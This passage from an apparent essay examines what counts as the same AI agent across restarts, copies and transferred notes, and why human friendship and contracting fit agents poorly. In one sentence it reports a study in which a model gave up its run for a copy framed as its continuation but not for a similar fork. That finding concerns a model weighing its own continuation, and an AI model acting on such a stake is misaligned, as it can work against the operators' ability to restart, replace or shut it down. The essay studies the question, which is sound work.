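When a human partner dies or is expelled from a group, everyone agrees on who has left. But an operator can restart an AI agent, run two copies of it, erase its notes or give them to another model, and whether the same agent continues after such a change depends on what counts as the agent.

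| What counts as the agent | Restarted with its notes | Restarted without its notes | Notes handed to a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Same agent | Same agent | Different agent |
| One continuous run | Different agent | Different agent | Different agent |
| The notes and instructions | Same agent | Different agent | Same agent |

Each answer suits some purposes. A developer investigating a fault cares about the weights. The publisher mostly wants the notes to survive, because they record what the museum's agent promised. An agent deciding whether to end its run for others gives up everything under the second answer and perhaps very little under the first. Perrault and Wilder found that one model made its own distinction, giving up its run for a copy described as its continuation but not for an equally similar fork.

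Copying also makes it unclear who should keep a promise. If the museum's agent agrees to search the archive and the museum then starts nine copies with the same notes, all ten have a record of promising. The publisher wants one search, but all ten might do it, or each might assume that another is doing it. Human promises seldom raise this problem, because the person who made the promise remains one person.

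The threat of exclusion does much to hold human groups together, as it did among Weber's Baptists, but it is a weak deterrent for an agent whose owner can easily replace it under a new name. This weakens the case for basing cooperation on either belonging or reputation, unless the owner bears the loss when the agent is excluded.

This uncertainty also affects what people might owe to agents. Perrier and Bennett point out that moral status is harder to debate when the thing in question is not stable over time. The question of whether an agent is conscious at a given moment is unclear if nobody can say what the agent is at that moment. It is similarly unclear who would benefit from a promise to keep an agent running, or from an agent's plea on behalf of its peers.

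### Human contracting is a poor model too

Human contracts, like human friendships, assume a kind of party that an AI agent may not be. Someone who signs a contract usually owns things that a court can take, will still exist when the work is due, remembers signing, and cares what happens to her afterwards. An agent may have no assets, stop running before the work is due, lose its notes, or come back as a different model. This weakens the argument, which defenders of contracts might make, that agents can do business even if they cannot be friends.

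When an AI agent acts for a museum, holding the museum liable makes the comparison with human contracting work, because the agent is then something like the museum's clerk. But when agents hire other agents several steps removed from any person, or when the principal is a shell company, that comparison fails almost as badly as the comparison with friendship.

Engineers also ran into the problem Durkheim described in their own work. Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer observe that designers hoped agents would produce their own contracts and norms by negotiating, although the institutions that enforce norms have to exist before anyone can negotiate a contract. Designers could not easily use strict control instead, because an electronic market needs some unpredictable individual action to work.

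They also cite a warning that applies to every view considered so far. A large system can fail even if all its agents mean well and follow the rules, because their actions interact in ways nobody planned. For example, a thousand considerate agents may all avoid a busy archive at noon and then overload it at one o'clock. A timetable might prevent this, but a better contract or a kinder disposition would not.

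### Comparing what the bonds do

The comparison with human bonds is still useful if it is about what the bonds do. Trust lets one party act before it has checked the other. The Hamburg report cites studies of companies that develop new products together. When these companies could not specify or price each side's contribution in advance, trust and reciprocity served them better than market dealings. They chose partners they knew from experience to be competent and fair. One researcher interviewed for the report was planning agents that would do something similar. They would record how well others' conduct matched their words and ask third parties about newcomers. Such records can do part of what trust does even if the agent feels no trust.

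Obligation makes a party keep its word even when doing so no longer benefits it. A tester can check whether an agent does this by letting the deposit lapse and seeing whether the agent still keeps its word. Belonging determines who may expect help without bargaining for it. A designer can reproduce that by giving agents a list of partners to favour, which would work from the first day without any shared history.

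The functions of a human bond do not have to occur together in AI agents. A human friend who helps without being asked usually also remembers past kindness, resents betrayal and would be hard to replace. A designer can build an agent that helps unasked but lacks the other traits, and may prefer to, since resentment is seldom useful in clerical work. But some functions are difficult to separate, such as favouring partners and excluding strangers. An agent that gives help without bargaining only to a list of partners shuts out strangers as effectively as one that loves its partners.
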